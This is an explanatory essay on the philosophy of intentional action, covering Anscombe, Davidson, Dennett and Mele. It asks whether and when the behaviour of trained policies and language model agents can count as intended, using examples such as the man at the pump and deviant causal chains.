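# Intentional action and artificial agents: when a policy's behaviour can be attributed to an agent as intended

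## What intentional action is and what a policy is

An intentional action is something an agent does on purpose, as opposed to something that happens to the agent, such as a sneeze, or that the agent causes by accident. The philosophy of action has mostly studied this difference in human beings, but people now ask whether computer programs act intentionally too. If a program deletes someone's files or breaks into a company's network, they want to know whether the program meant to do it and, if not, whether anyone did.

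A woman comes home after midnight and flips the switch in the hall so that she can see the stairs. She knows the light will wake the dog, and it does. The light also alerts a burglar in the kitchen, whom she doesn't know about. Seeing the stairs is her aim, and flipping the switch and turning on the light are her means to it. Waking the dog is a side effect, because she foresaw it but it was neither her aim nor a means to it. Alerting the burglar is an accident, because she didn't know he was there.

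The example of the switch and the burglar comes from Donald Davidson, an American philosopher whose papers from 1963 onward shaped much of the field. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* explains that, for Davidson, the person at the switch does only one thing, which is to move a part of her body. "Flipping the switch", "turning on the light" and "alerting the burglar" all describe that one movement, which is intentional under the first two descriptions and unintentional under the last. Whether she did something intentionally therefore depends on how it is described. Alerting the burglar still counts as something she did, because the same movement was intentional under another description. If a sleeping guest had rolled against the switch, the burglar would also have been alerted, but nobody would have acted, because the movement would not have been intentional under any description.

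The dog is a harder case because philosophers disagree about side effects. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), people sometimes count as doing something intentionally when they foresaw it but did not intend it. So "she didn't intend to wake the dog" and "she didn't wake the dog intentionally" may be different claims.

### Three uses of "intention"

Anscombe (1957) begins *Intention* by dividing the subject into three parts. The first is acting intentionally, as when the woman flips the switch. The second is the intention with which someone acts, meaning their further aim, as when she flips the switch with the intention of seeing the stairs. The third is intention for the future. For example, on the bus home she may already have intended to phone her sister on Sunday.

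These do not always occur together. Someone who drums their fingers on a table for no particular reason does it intentionally but with no further aim, and someone can intend to write a book review without having opened the book. Davidson first hoped to avoid treating intentions as separate mental states. He took talk of an intention to be only a way of redescribing an action in terms of the desire and belief behind it. But the person who hasn't opened the book has not acted yet, so there is no action to redescribe. This second case led Davidson to change his mind, and most philosophers since have treated intention as a mental state and used it to explain both intentional action and acting with a further aim. Some followers of Anscombe disagree, holding that to intend to do something is already to be under way towards doing it, even if only barely.

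The disagreement affects where one would look for intention in a machine. If an intention is a state that produces behaviour, one would look for that state inside the program. If intending is a way of being in the course of doing something, the structure of the whole activity matters more, and searching inside the program could fail to reveal the intention.

Intention is often confused with "intentionality", the philosophical term for a mental state's power to be about something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* traces the modern form of the idea to the nineteenth-century philosopher Franz Brentano, and warns against this confusion. A belief that Paris is rainy, a fear of Paris and a memory of Paris are all about Paris, but none of them is an intention to do anything. Intentions are just one of many kinds of mental state that are about something. So if researchers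 find that part of a program represents a locked door, that doesn't settle whether the program intends to open it.

### Policies, rewards and language model agents

A policy is a rule that maps what an agent observes to what it does next. A simple example is "if the light is red, stop; if it is green, go." Policies are often probabilistic, in which case π(a | s) denotes the probability that the policy π picks action a in situation s. Current systems usually learn their policies through training.

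A reward is a number that scores what happens during training, such as 1 point when a cleaning robot reaches its charging dock and 0 at every other step. Learning by such scores is called reinforcement learning, and its standard mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. This has five ingredients:

- a set of states the world can be in
- a set of actions
- the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′
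- a reward for each step
- a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less

"Markov" refers to the assumption that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. The goal of training is to find a policy with a high expected return, where the return is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + ….

Suppose the cleaning robot lives in a corridor of three squares with the dock in square 3, that it can move left or right, and that γ is 0.9. From square 1, going right twice earns a return of 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Going right, left, right and right again gets the robot to the same dock, but two steps later, and the return is 0.9³, or about 0.73. Training therefore favours a policy of two lines: in square 1 go right, in square 2 go right. (A real robot sees only part of its surroundings, so its policy has to work from observations, often together with some memory of earlier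 ones.)

The dock does not appear in those two lines. The reward was part of the training, and there may be no reward signal at all once the robot is in somebody's flat. The reward explains how the robot came to have this policy, but an intention is supposed to be something of the robot's own. So the fact that reaching the dock earned points in training doesn't by itself show that the robot goes right in order to reach the dock, though that may turn out to be a fair description.

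Language model agents also have policies, though far larger ones. A language model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers adjusted in training, that assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text given the text so far. A language model agent runs such a model in a loop. Suppose a user asks an agent to find out why a web page loads slowly. The model writes a command to list the largest files. An ordinary program runs the command and adds the result to the text, the model writes its next command from the longer text, and this repeats until the model writes that it has finished. The transcript is the record of the messages, the commands and any reasoning the model wrote down. In terms of a policy, the text so far is the observation and the next message or command is the action.

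### Intentions in the code

The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in 1987 that an intention is more than a strong desire because it settles what one will do and organises further planning around it. Programmers took up this idea in "belief-desire-intention" programs, whose intentions one could, in a manner of speaking, look up. The survey *BDI Agent Architectures* traces research on these programs back to Bratman's book and to early software such as the Procedural Reasoning System. Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, tried to connect the theory of such agents to working implementations, which had until then developed largely separately. One program of this kind managed air traffic in tests at Sydney airport.

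Theorists wrote about belief, desire and intention in formal logic, but in working programs, as Rao (1996) noted, the three had tended to be plain data structures, meaning stored lists and records. A delivery robot of this kind might have a belief list containing "door 3 is locked" and "the key is at reception", and a goal list containing "parcel in room 12". When it adopts a plan from its library of ready-made plans, the steps go into its intention list: fetch the key, open door 3, deliver the parcel. A programmer who wonders why the robot is heading for reception, away from room 12, can pause it and print the intention list.

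The list is a candidate for an intention because it maintains a commitment and drives the robot's next steps. Its label is little evidence, since the robot would behave exactly the same if the list were renamed "queue". Someone could reasonably deny that this role is enough for an intention, but it is clear which part of the program plays it.

A trained network has no such list. In *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, Longin (2020) contrasts "top-down" systems, whose developers write the rules of behaviour, with "bottom-up" ones, whose developers supply a learning algorithm and an environment to learn in. Nobody writes the rules of a bottom-up system, so nobody labels them. The network may well contain something that plays the same role as the robot's intention list, but if so it is spread over millions or billions of numbers, and finding it takes experiments.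 Language model agents complicate this a little, because many of them write out a plan in plain English before they start. The plan looks just like the printed list, but the delivery robot's programmer knows that the list drives the robot, whereas one has to find out whether the written plan drives the model.

### Dennett's three stances

In *Intentional Systems*, the American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971) described three ways to predict a chess computer's next move. From the physical stance, one would trace the machine's electrical state and apply the laws of physics, which is possible in principle but hopeless in practice. From the design stance, one relies on knowing what the machine is built to do. People can predict in this way that an alarm clock will ring at seven without knowing whether it contains springs or chips, but the prediction fails if the clock is broken. A good chess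 program's design is too complicated to follow, so the best remaining approach is to assume that the program will make the most rational move, given the aim of winning and the position on the board. This is the intentional stance. Without examining the system's inner workings, one treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want, and predicts that it will do whatever serves those wants given those beliefs.

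In 1971 Dennett held that taking this stance commits a person to very little. The definition "does not say that Intentional systems really have beliefs and desires", only that ascribing them helps with prediction and explanation. Dennett called the choice of stance pragmatic. The same person can take the intentional stance when playing against the computer and the physical stance when repairing it. Taking the intentional stance implies nothing about consciousness or moral standing. A successful prediction also doesn't support any particular account of how the machine works inside, because the prediction didn't rely on one. Dennett capitalised "Intentional" to mark the philosophers' sense of aboutness and distinguish it from intentional action.

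Ten years later, Dennett (1981) made the much stronger claim in *True Believers* that any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in detail is a believer in the fullest sense, and that there is nothing more to being one. An obvious objection is that this makes everything a believer, since even a lectern behaves exactly like something that wants to stay where it is. Dennett replied that the strategy adds nothing in that case, because everyone already knew the lectern would stay put.

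Another worry is that whether something has beliefs would depend on who is looking. Dennett answered that people are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but whether it works is an objective fact. He imagined Martians who could predict a stockbroker's every finger movement from physics alone. If that was all they saw, they would miss a pattern that exists whether or not they notice it. Countless other finger movements would have placed the same order for 500 shares, with the same effect on the market.

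The modest version of 1971 seems hard to object to, but the 1981 version is a substantial thesis that many philosophers reject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* contrasts Dennett's approach with realist views, on which a system has beliefs and intentions only if it has the right internal states with the right content. Dennett's approach poses no obvious obstacle to intentional agency in AI systems, while on a realist view it is far from clear that they have it. Strasser and Wilby (2023), in *The AI-Stance*, object on more practical grounds that the intentional stance applies to an artificial system only within the domain it was built for. This fits a chess program well but a language model agent less well, because it is hard to say where such an agent's domain ends.

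Even the strong version is mainly about belief and desire. Suppose someone uses the stance to predict correctly that a chess program will leave a knight alone because it would lose a rook by taking it. Saying that the program protected its rook intentionally still requires an account of what acting intentionally is.

### What has to be settled in each case

The first step with any particular machine is to decide whether it is an agent at all, and definitions of agency differ. Barandiaran and colleagues count a bacterium as a minimal agent because it is distinct from its surroundings, regulates its exchanges with them, and does so according to its own norm of staying alive. They don't think artificial systems qualify. Longin applies the same three conditions and concludes that all artificial systems do, since each has a goal such as reducing error or maximising reward. This conclusion seems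 premature, because the third condition requires norms that the system itself generates, and developers supply these goals. With language model agents, we also have to decide whether the agent would be the model, a single run of it, or a group of runs working together.

Whether an agent acted intentionally depends on how the action is described. Suppose a language model agent deletes a folder to free up disk space, and the folder held the only copy of somebody's photographs. The agent may have freed up space intentionally without intentionally destroying the photographs.

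The last question is what evidence would show that a behaviour was intended. One could change a single feature of the situation and see whether the behaviour changes, read the transcript, or look inside the network. This question rests on a more philosophical dispute about whether the right pattern of behaviour is only a sign of intention or is all that intention consists in.

Two accounts of intentional action have dominated the field. For Anscombe, an action is intentional if the question "Why?", understood as a request for the agent's reasons, applies to it, and the agent knows what it is doing without having to observe itself. On the causal theory, which Davidson pioneered and Alfred Mele developed further, behaviour is intentional if the agent's reasons or intentions cause it in the right way.

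## The man at the pump: Anscombe's account of intentional action

In the middle of *Intention*, Anscombe uses an invented case to work out what makes an action intentional. By moving his arm up and down, a man works a pump that refills a house's drinking-water tank. Someone has poisoned the water at its source, so the man is also poisoning the people inside the house. They lead a murderous government, and the man, who knows about the poison, wants them dead so that better people can take over.

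The man is also contracting muscles whose names he doesn't know, casting a moving shadow on the ground and wearing out the pump. To separate what he does intentionally from the rest, Anscombe suggests asking him "Why?" He is moving his arm to work the pump, working the pump to refill the tank, and refilling the tank to poison the people in the house. Each answer gives his reason for what came before and describes the same activity in wider terms. Asking why he is casting a shadow gets no answer of this kind, because he isn't doing it for any purpose and may not have noticed it.

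The answers put four descriptions in order, each a means to the next: moving his arm, working the pump, refilling the tank, poisoning the people. For Anscombe, all four describe one action, and the last gives the intention behind the others. The man moves his arm, for example, with the intention of poisoning the people.

The questions can go on after that, but at some point the answers stop describing what he is doing. The man may say that once the leaders are dead, good people will govern and everyone will live well. In *The Intention of Intention*, Millgram (2026) attributes this change to the limits of the man's understanding. The man knows how pumping gets poison into the house, but he has no comparable grasp of how the deaths would lead to a perfect society. So he isn't creating a perfect society by moving his arm, though he may be moving it in the hope of one.

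The man's beliefs also limit what he can truthfully answer. According to Anscombe, someone who does one thing to bring about another can't dismiss the news that it won't work. Someone who knows the camera is in the basement is not going upstairs to get it, even if they say they are.

### Answers that turn the question away

*A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31* (Speaks, 2004) uses everyday examples to distinguish several uses of "Why?" Someone who says the cafeteria has french fries today may, when asked why, cite a sign as evidence. Someone who says the lights went out may cite a blown fuse as the cause. A man who walks out of a lecture may say he needs more coffee, which is his reason for acting, and this is the use Anscombe has in mind. But defining an intentional action as one for which the agent had reasons explains little, because it is hard to say what a reason for acting is without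 already knowing what an intentional action is. Anscombe tries to avoid this circle by looking at answers that deny that the question applies.

The simplest of these is "I was not aware I was doing that." Oedipus struck a man on the road without knowing that the man was his father. In the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998), Michael Thompson uses the story to illustrate what "under a description" means. With one blow, Oedipus intentionally struck a man and unintentionally struck his father. Thompson adds that the question also does not apply if the agent knows of the action only by observing it, as when the man at the pump sees his own shadow moving.

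Involuntary movements are harder to exclude, because "involuntary" more or less means "not intentional", so using the word would make the account circular again. Anscombe instead uses the example of the jerk that people sometimes give as they drop off to sleep. They can tell without looking that their leg jerked, but they can't tell in the same direct way what made it jerk. Someone who says "I knocked the cup off the table because I was startled" does know the cause without investigation, yet it isn't a reason for knocking over the cup. Anscombe calls this a mental cause and needs further tests to tell it apart from a reason. One test is that reasons involve some idea of good or harm. A man who kills his brother's murderer in revenge thinks of the killing as harm returned for harm, while a startled person has no such thought about knocking over the cup.

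In Anscombe's view, the question "Why?" still applies when the answer is "For no particular reason." Someone doodling during a phone call can give this answer and still be doodling intentionally.

Suppose the man at the pump knows about the poison but has no interest in politics. Asked why he is poisoning the people, he says, "I didn't care about that, I was only doing my job." Anscombe holds that this answer, too, is not one that marks an action as intentional. He refills the tank intentionally, but the poisoning is a side effect, like waking the dog in the example of the light switch. He may still be guilty of something terrible. Anscombe denies, however, that people can settle what they intended just by saying so. If the man had fetched the poison himself, saying that he was only there for the wages would not make the poisoning unintentional.

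### Practical knowledge and the shopping list

Unlike a neighbour looking over the wall, the man doesn't have to watch his arm to find out that he is pumping. Anscombe calls his knowledge of what he is doing "practical knowledge" and says that he has it "without observation".

Readers have had a lot of trouble with the phrase. Anscombe introduces it with the example of knowing the position of one's limbs. People usually know whether a knee is bent without working it out from a separate sensation, such as a tingle. But poisoning a household involves much more than the position of a limb. Anscombe raises the obvious objection that there must be two things to know: what the man means to do, which he knows directly, and what is really happening, which he can learn only by looking. If the pipe has burst, for example, the tank isn't filling even if he thinks it is.

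Anscombe describes a man going round a shop with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he puts in his basket. The two lists may end up identical, but they are related to the basket in opposite ways. Suppose both lists say "butter" but the basket contains margarine. The detective's mistake is in his list, and he should correct it. The shopper's mistake is in what he did, and he puts it right by going back for butter. It would be ridiculous for him to change his list to "margarine" instead. Philosophers now call this a difference in "direction of fit".

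Practical knowledge is supposed to resemble the shopper's list. The man's idea of what he is doing is the standard for what happens at the pump, so if the two don't match, the first thing to fix is the pumping. Anscombe also considers someone who directs a building project without seeing the site. The director knows what the workers are building because the director gives the orders. If the workers ignore the orders, though, it is hard to say what the director knows, and Anscombe treats this as a real problem.

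The distinction between the two lists also applies to the written plans of language model agents. Suppose an agent's plan includes the step "delete the temporary files", and the agent deletes the wrong folder. The plan works like the shopper's list if the agent then restores the folder and deletes the right one, and like the detective's if the agent rewrites the plan to match what it did.

The shopper's list records a decision but not the thinking behind it. For that Anscombe goes back to Aristotle's "practical syllogism", a piece of reasoning that starts from something wanted and ends in an action. For the man at the pump it might go like this:

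- The leaders' deaths would let better people take over.
- They will die if they drink poisoned water.
- They drink from the tank, and this pump fills the tank from a poisoned source.
- So he pumps.

This reasoning shows how pumping serves something he wants, but Anscombe insists that it doesn't prove that he ought to pump, or even try to. It follows the chain of "Why?" questions in reverse, from the deaths to the movement of his arm.

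The man need not have gone through these steps in his head. Anscombe calls it absurd to write such reasoning out in full, as if people thought that way every time they paid a bill. The steps are meant to describe an order in the action. So the absence of such reasoning in a machine wouldn't show that it acted unintentionally. A transcript of such reasoning wouldn't settle the matter either, because the steps have to match the order of what the machine does.

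The reasoning must also start from something an agent can intelligibly want. One can keep asking "What for?" until the agent says what is desirable about it, for example that it is pleasant or a duty, and then the question has no further use.

### Why an intention is not an extra ingredient

Anscombe says that the first thing to consider in studying intention is what a person actually does. She rejects the natural idea that the man pumps intentionally because of a separate event in his mind, an intention that comes first and sets his arm going. Causal theories build on a version of that idea. Anscombe's approach gets some support from the fact that anyone can look into a room and say that one person is reading and another is making tea. Speaks replies that this confuses how we find something out with what the thing is, since physicists learn about electrons from blips on a measuring device,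 but electrons don't depend on the blips.

Millgram reconstructs a more ambitious argument of Anscombe's. Suppose an intentional action is a movement, such as muscles contracting in an arm, made intentional by an intention added from outside. The movement fits many descriptions, but the action is intentional under only some of them, so the added intention has to select those. But if the intention is separate from the movement, nothing ties its selection to what is happening. Someone chopping vegetables could be enlisting in the army, given the right intention. That is absurd, so the intention can't be a separate addition.

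Millgram doesn't find this convincing on its own. Apparently Michael Bratman doesn't either, since he has read Anscombe carefully and still treats intentions as mental states. A state that guides someone's actions has to fit the circumstances and what the person has done so far, so a state that could guide someone through chopping vegetables could not also be an intention to enlist.

This reply seems right. Anscombe's argument works against the idea that an intention is a mere label on a movement, like the name on the delivery robot's list. It doesn't rule out an inner state that steers behaviour, and philosophers have started to look for such states in language models. On the AITEC podcast, Iwan Williams of the University of Copenhagen drew on several case studies to argue that current models have internal representations that resemble intentions in some respects but not in others. Anscombe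 would consider inner states the wrong place to start, but looking for them could still reveal something important.

### The cat and the bird

Anscombe thinks that animals have intentions too, although they can't answer questions. *See, Its Eye is Fixed on It* (Richter, 2020) goes through the main passages. Wittgenstein, who taught Anscombe, had suggested that a cat stalking a bird is the natural expression of an intention. Anscombe objected to the word "expression". A car that stalls is about to stop, but nobody would say that the stalling expresses this. Emotions have natural expressions, such as a cry of fear, but the expression of an intention is always conventional, as when somebody says "I'm going to catch that bird." A cat can have an intention but can't express it, because it can't say that or anything equivalent.

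Anscombe justifies ascribing an intention to the cat by how people describe it. They say it is stalking a bird by crouching and slinking along, just as they say the man is refilling the tank by pumping. The question "Why?" also applies to the cat's crouching, although an observer gives the answer, which is that the cat is stalking the bird: "see, its eye is fixed on it".

In a later paper, "Under a Description", Anscombe imagines a bird that lands on a twig to peck at some seed. Someone has smeared the twig with bird-lime, a sticky substance used to trap birds. Landing on the twig and landing in the bird-lime are the same landing, which is intentional under the first description and unintentional under the second. Anscombe rejected some readers' assumption that this would require the bird to think in descriptions: "That the bird is not a language-user has no bearing on this."

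Philosophers disagree about what makes one description of what the bird is doing right and another wrong, given that the bird can't correct anybody. Richard Moran and Martin Stone argue that expressing an intention in words is what allows a later action to count as a mistake. Richter points out that a dog can bark up the wrong tree without having said anything. Gustafsson (2012), in *Anscombe on Animal Intention*, distinguishes how animals manifest intentions from how people express them. Richter reports a later version of the argument in which the standard comes from biology, so the bird means to reach the seed because pecking at seed is good for birds of its kind. He thinks this is too complicated and not what Anscombe says. Dogs chase balls, which does them no particular good, and try to eat chocolate, which can poison them, yet anyone can see what they are trying to do.

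A machine has no species whose needs could determine its aims, so the biological answer would leave most machines without intentions. Richter's answer leaves open whether machines have intentions, but it relies on people being good at seeing what an animal is trying to do. People have had much less practice at this with machines than with cats, and designers can make a machine look purposeful when it isn't.

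### What the account would require of a machine

Anscombe was not writing about machines, and she may not have been offering a theory at all. Wiseman argues in *The Intended and Unintended Consequences of Intention* that later philosophers wrongly treated her book as a first draft of a theory of action, when its purpose was to describe how people use the concept of intention. Anyone applying her account to a machine still has to decide which part of it makes an action intentional, and there are at least three candidates.

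On the least demanding reading, a means-end order in behaviour is enough for intentional action, as it seems to be for the cat. Many machines could then act intentionally. The cleaning robot reaches its dock by going right in the corridor, and it would need neither words nor self-knowledge. But people can read such an order into almost anything, and could say that a river runs downhill in order to reach the sea. The example of the camera in the basement suggests a way to check. If someone moves the dock to the other end of the corridor in plain view and the robot still goes right, then it was not going right in order to reach the dock.

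A stricter reading requires the agent itself to be able to answer "Why?" On this reading, the cleaning robot has no intentions, but a language model agent seems much more likely to qualify, since it can usually explain each of its commands when asked. The cat has no intentions either, which contradicts Anscombe, so the requirement could apply at most to creatures that use language. Giving an answer is also not enough, because a language model has learned from human writing what reasons people give and could offer a sensible reason for a command that it issued because of something else. The man who says he is only there for the wages also has a sensible answer, and whether it is true depends on the rest of what he did.

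Wong, in *Interrogating artificial agency*, takes this stricter reading to be the standard view among philosophers of action, including causal theorists. On that view, only human beings are genuine agents, because only they have the capacity for reason. Wong worries that this view is biased towards creatures built like us. But judging by behaviour alone is too permissive, since people attribute agency even to triangles moving on a screen. Wong therefore wants evidence of both how a system behaves and how it works inside. Wong's doubts about ChatGPT rested partly on its weak results on ARC, a set of visual puzzles that test abstract reasoning. That part is out of date, because later models have done far better on these puzzles, but this doesn't affect Wong's point that we need to know how a system works.

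On the most demanding reading, the agent must have practical knowledge. Frey (2023) defends a strong form of this view, on which acting intentionally just is self-consciously carrying out a certain rational order. On Frey's view, knowing what one is doing is the same as knowing the supposed good of doing it. A machine would have to know what it was doing without relying on observation, and this knowledge would have to shape what it did.

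A language model agent resembles both the detective and the shopper. Like the detective, it learns what it has been doing by reading a record, in this case the transcript. But the transcript also contains its plan, and its next command depends on that plan as the shopper's next purchase depends on the list. The transcript may therefore be serving as both lists at once. Reading it doesn't by itself disqualify the agent, since a forgetful shopper also has to look at the list. The test is whether the model has any access to what it is doing beyond what an outsider could get from the same transcript, and researchers have begun to study this experimentally.

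Zhang and Varshney's *Conceptualizing Agency* applies the idea of practical knowledge to AI, focusing mainly on the human user. They imagine a man who is sketching a robot and lets an AI tool draw the arm. Asked why the arm has that shading, he can only say that the AI did it that way. He has lost some of his practical knowledge, because he no longer knows, without looking, what he is doing and why. People who work together also rely on each other's knowledge. A sailor hauling on a rope in a storm may not know the captain's plan, but can defer to the captain, who does. Zhang and Varshney argue that nobody can defer to an AI system in this way, because it isn't conscious and so can't take part in giving and receiving reasons, which its explanations only simulate.

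The worry about users seems sound when a user accepts whatever the tool produces. It is less convincing when the user gives detailed instructions and rejects results that don't follow them, since that user is in much the same position as the director of the building project. Zhang and Varshney assume without argument that the AI system isn't conscious. Even if they are right, Anscombe's account wouldn't imply that the system has no intentions, because it allows that a cat has intentions even though a cat can't exchange reasons with anyone either.

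### The carbon copier

Donald Davidson came up with the best-known counterexample to the claim that people must know what they are intentionally doing. A man writes on a stack of paper with carbon paper between the sheets, pressing hard to try to make ten copies at once. He doubts that the marks are getting through to the bottom sheet. If they are, he is making ten copies, and he seems to be doing so intentionally, even though he doesn't know or even believe that he is.

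Many philosophers have responded by weakening the claim. Özaltun (2016) lists several versions, including one on which what the agent knows need not be true and one on which the agent needs only some true beliefs about what is going on. Kieran Setiya suggests that whenever people do something intentionally, there is *something* they do in the belief that they are doing it. The copier meets this condition because he knows that he is pressing hard. Speaks accepts the weaker claim but notes that it can no longer be used to pick out which actions are intentional. The woman at the light switch also meets the condition, though she doesn't alert the burglar intentionally.

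Followers of Anscombe also reply that practical knowledge concerns an action in progress, which may be going badly. A man can be baking a cake even though the first one has burnt and he has had to start again. Similarly, the copier can know that he is making ten copies if he will check the sheets and redo any that are too faint. If he gets only one try and has no idea whether it will work, his success starts to look like winning a lottery, and it is less obvious that he made ten copies intentionally. This reply works well for the copier who can redo sheets, but it is less persuasive for the one who gets a single try, since pressing hard, unlike buying a lottery ticket, is a sensible method.

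Campbell, in *An Epistemology for Practical Knowledge*, offers a different solution, suggesting that practical knowledge involves intention where ordinary knowledge involves belief. The copier intends to make ten copies, so on this view his not believing that he is succeeding would not by itself show that he lacks practical knowledge. The difficulty is that philosophers have nearly always taken knowledge to require belief.

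Mistakes cause a related difficulty, which Ometto and Miltenburg (2024), in *The factivity of practical knowledge*, describe as a threat to accounts like Anscombe's. The shopper who picks up margarine by accident thinks he is buying butter, but he can't know that he is, because he isn't. The shopping list shows where his mistake lies, but he still seems to have been wrong at the time about what he was doing.

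Speaks also gives an example of this knowledge without intention. A dizzy woman who is falling over can feel that she is falling, and may know just as directly that dizziness is the cause, but she doesn't fall intentionally. So knowing without observation what one is doing and why isn't enough to make the action intentional. Speaks suspects instead that people have this special knowledge of their actions because the actions are intentional.

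The copier example is a reason not to require that a machine know it is succeeding in order to act intentionally. Language model agents often try a fix that may well fail, then run a test to see whether it worked. If the fix works, it would be odd to deny that the agent repaired the program intentionally because it had doubts, since nobody would deny this of a human programmer with the same doubts. At most, the agent would have to know what it was trying to do.

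### Actions done for no reason

O'Brien, in *Actions and questions*, also challenges the "Why?" question, using actions that people do for no particular reason, such as idly raising a hand. Anscombe had argued that the question still applies when the answer is "no reason", just as "How much money is in your pocket?" still applies when the answer is "none". O'Brien thinks the comparison fails because "How much?" allows for zero, while asking for a person's reason assumes that there is one. "No reason" corrects that assumption, in the way that "I didn't steal them!" corrects someone who asks why you stole the tarts. If O'Brien is right, the question doesn't properly apply to some intentional actions.

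An Anscombean could answer that the question "Why?" applies as long as it brings out the agent's practical knowledge, and the person raising a hand knows that this is all they are doing. O'Brien replies that practical knowledge alone then explains what makes the action intentional, and the question is redundant. Another defence is that the question applies to typical intentional actions and that idle ones are defective cases. But an idle action may involve know-how, control and awareness of what one is doing, so O'Brien sees nothing defective about it. Adults usually act for reasons because they can weigh them, and that is enough to explain why the question is usually a good one to ask.

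Anscombe also argues that there would be no such thing as intentional action if the answer to "Why?" were always "for no particular reason". O'Brien allows that people may learn the concept by asking for and giving reasons, but it doesn't follow that every intentional action has one. The two points are compatible, because an occasional idle action makes sense against a background of actions done for reasons, and a creature that never did anything for a reason would be hard to see as acting at all.

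If O'Brien is right, a machine's failure to give a reason on some occasion doesn't show that its behaviour was unintentional. It would be more useful to find out whether the machine can weigh reasons in general and whether it controls what it does.

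## The lucky code: Davidson, Mele and the need for control

A nuclear reactor is about to explode, and the only man in the control room can stop it by typing the right ten-digit code into a computer. He doesn't know the code, and there are ten billion possibilities. He types the first ten digits that come into his head, and they happen to be right. Alfred Mele and Paul Moser used a case of this kind in their 1994 paper "Intentional Action". The man wanted to prevent the explosion, tried to, and succeeded by trying, yet in their view he didn't prevent it intentionally.

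Anscombe's question "Why?" doesn't distinguish the man from an engineer who knows the code. He can say that he is typing to stop the explosion, and he knows without observation that this is what he is trying to do. The engineer could give the same answer while making the same ten keystrokes. But if the code had been different, she would have known that code and typed it, while he would still have typed the same digits. Because of differences like this, many philosophers add a control condition, which requires that success come from the agent's skill or guidance and not from luck.

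Ordinary people may be more willing to call such an action intentional. Quillien, in *Luck and intentional action*, describes a 2005 experiment by Thomas Nadelhoffer in which participants said that a man in this position had intentionally prevented the explosion. Either their answers can be explained in a way that is consistent with the control condition, or the condition is too strict.

### Reasons as causes

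The control condition is a response to a problem in the causal theory of action. Davidson's 1963 paper, which opens *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), begins with the claim that an agent who acts for a reason must have a "pro attitude" (any kind of wanting or valuing) towards actions of a certain kind, and must believe that this action is of that kind. The woman at the light switch wants to see the stairs and believes that flipping the switch will let her. Davidson calls this pair of attitude and belief a primary reason.

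People often have more reasons than they act on. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Larry goes to Gus the barber because he wants a haircut. He would also like a bottle of cream soda, and believes that Gus sells it, but that isn't why he goes. Either reason would make the trip sensible, so something else must make the haircut his reason for going. Davidson answers that the wish for a haircut caused Larry to go and the wish for a soda didn't.

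Davidson's argument is more of a challenge than a proof, since it relies on there being no better account of the word "because". Some philosophers have offered an alternative. Suppose Mary eats asparagus because it is healthy, though she also finds it delicious. She would have eaten it even if it had no taste, but not if it had been unhealthy. These philosophers think these facts show what Mary was aiming at, without any further claim about causes. But it is hard to see why the facts would hold unless something in Mary was producing her behaviour, which is roughly what Davidson thought.

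Davidson's opponents had two main arguments against the view that reasons are causes. One was that a cause must be separate from its effect, whereas wanting to signal a turn is part of what makes raising an arm intentional signalling. The encyclopedia gives sunburn as a counterexample. A burn counts as sunburn only if the sun caused it, but the sun and the burn are still separate things.

The other reason was that causes require laws, and no strict law connects wanting a haircut with going to a barber. Davidson replied that a hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times* can cause a catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*, although no law mentions newspapers. Some law must cover the two events, but it may describe them in different terms, such as those of neurology. In the same way, a reason could be a cause inside a trained network even if the only exact regularities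 there concern the numbers that make up the network.

If reasons are causes, people can also be wrong about their own reasons. Davidson imagines someone who poisons Charles, wanting both to spare him pain and to get him out of the way. The poisoner may sincerely name the kinder motive and be wrong about which one caused the act. A language model's explanation of why it issued a command could be wrong in the same way without being a lie.

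### The climber, the nephew and the pigs

In 1963 Davidson expected to be able to say exactly when reasons make an action intentional. Ten years later he had given up, largely because of one example. A climber is holding another man on a rope and wants to be rid of the weight and the danger. He knows he could do this by loosening his grip. The thought unnerves him so badly that his hands loosen and the other man falls. The climber has a reason to let go, and it causes his grip to loosen, but he doesn't let go intentionally.

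Roderick Chisholm had already described a similar case. A nephew wants to kill his uncle to inherit a fortune. Thinking about it upsets him so much that he drives wildly and runs over and kills a man in the street, without realising that the man is his uncle.

Philosophers call these routes from reason to result deviant, or wayward, causal chains. The deviance can also come after the agent has acted. In an example that Davidson credits to Daniel Bennett, a man shoots at his enemy and misses, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the enemy to death. Unlike the climber, the gunman acts intentionally, since he means to fire the gun, but the killing comes about too oddly to count as intentional.

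Mele (1987), in *Intentional Action and Wayward Causal Chains*, borrows two terms for this difference from the philosopher Myles Brand. "Antecedential" waywardness occurs between the agent's state of mind and the movement, as with the climber, and "consequential" waywardness occurs between the movement and its result, as with the pigs. (Mele and Moser later called them primary and secondary deviance.) Brand had proposed that an action is intentional if it is part of the agent's plan and the agent follows that plan in acting. This excludes both cases, since the climber was following no plan when his hands slipped and the gunman's plan didn't include pigs.

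Mele found a third kind of case that Brand's proposal doesn't rule out. Fred is taking a multiple-choice test. He first circles the letters of the answers he is sure of on the question sheet, and later copies those letters onto an answer sheet. For question 45 he is confident that the answer is "bee", which is next to the letter "a". His pencil slips and he circles "b", which happens to be correct. When he copies his answers, he sees the circled "b" and fills in that space, intending to give the right answer. He does exactly what he plans to do at that moment, and his intention leads to the action in the normal way. But he has this plan only by accident, so he doesn't give the right answer intentionally. Mele calls this tertiary waywardness.

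The same kind of accident can happen to language model agents that work from their own notes. Suppose an agent concludes that a fault is in one file, writes down the name of another by mistake, and an hour later edits the file named in its notes. If the fault was actually in that second file, the agent has repaired the program by following its plan. Someone who read only the last part of the transcript would see that the agent followed its plan and succeeded, but would miss the slip.

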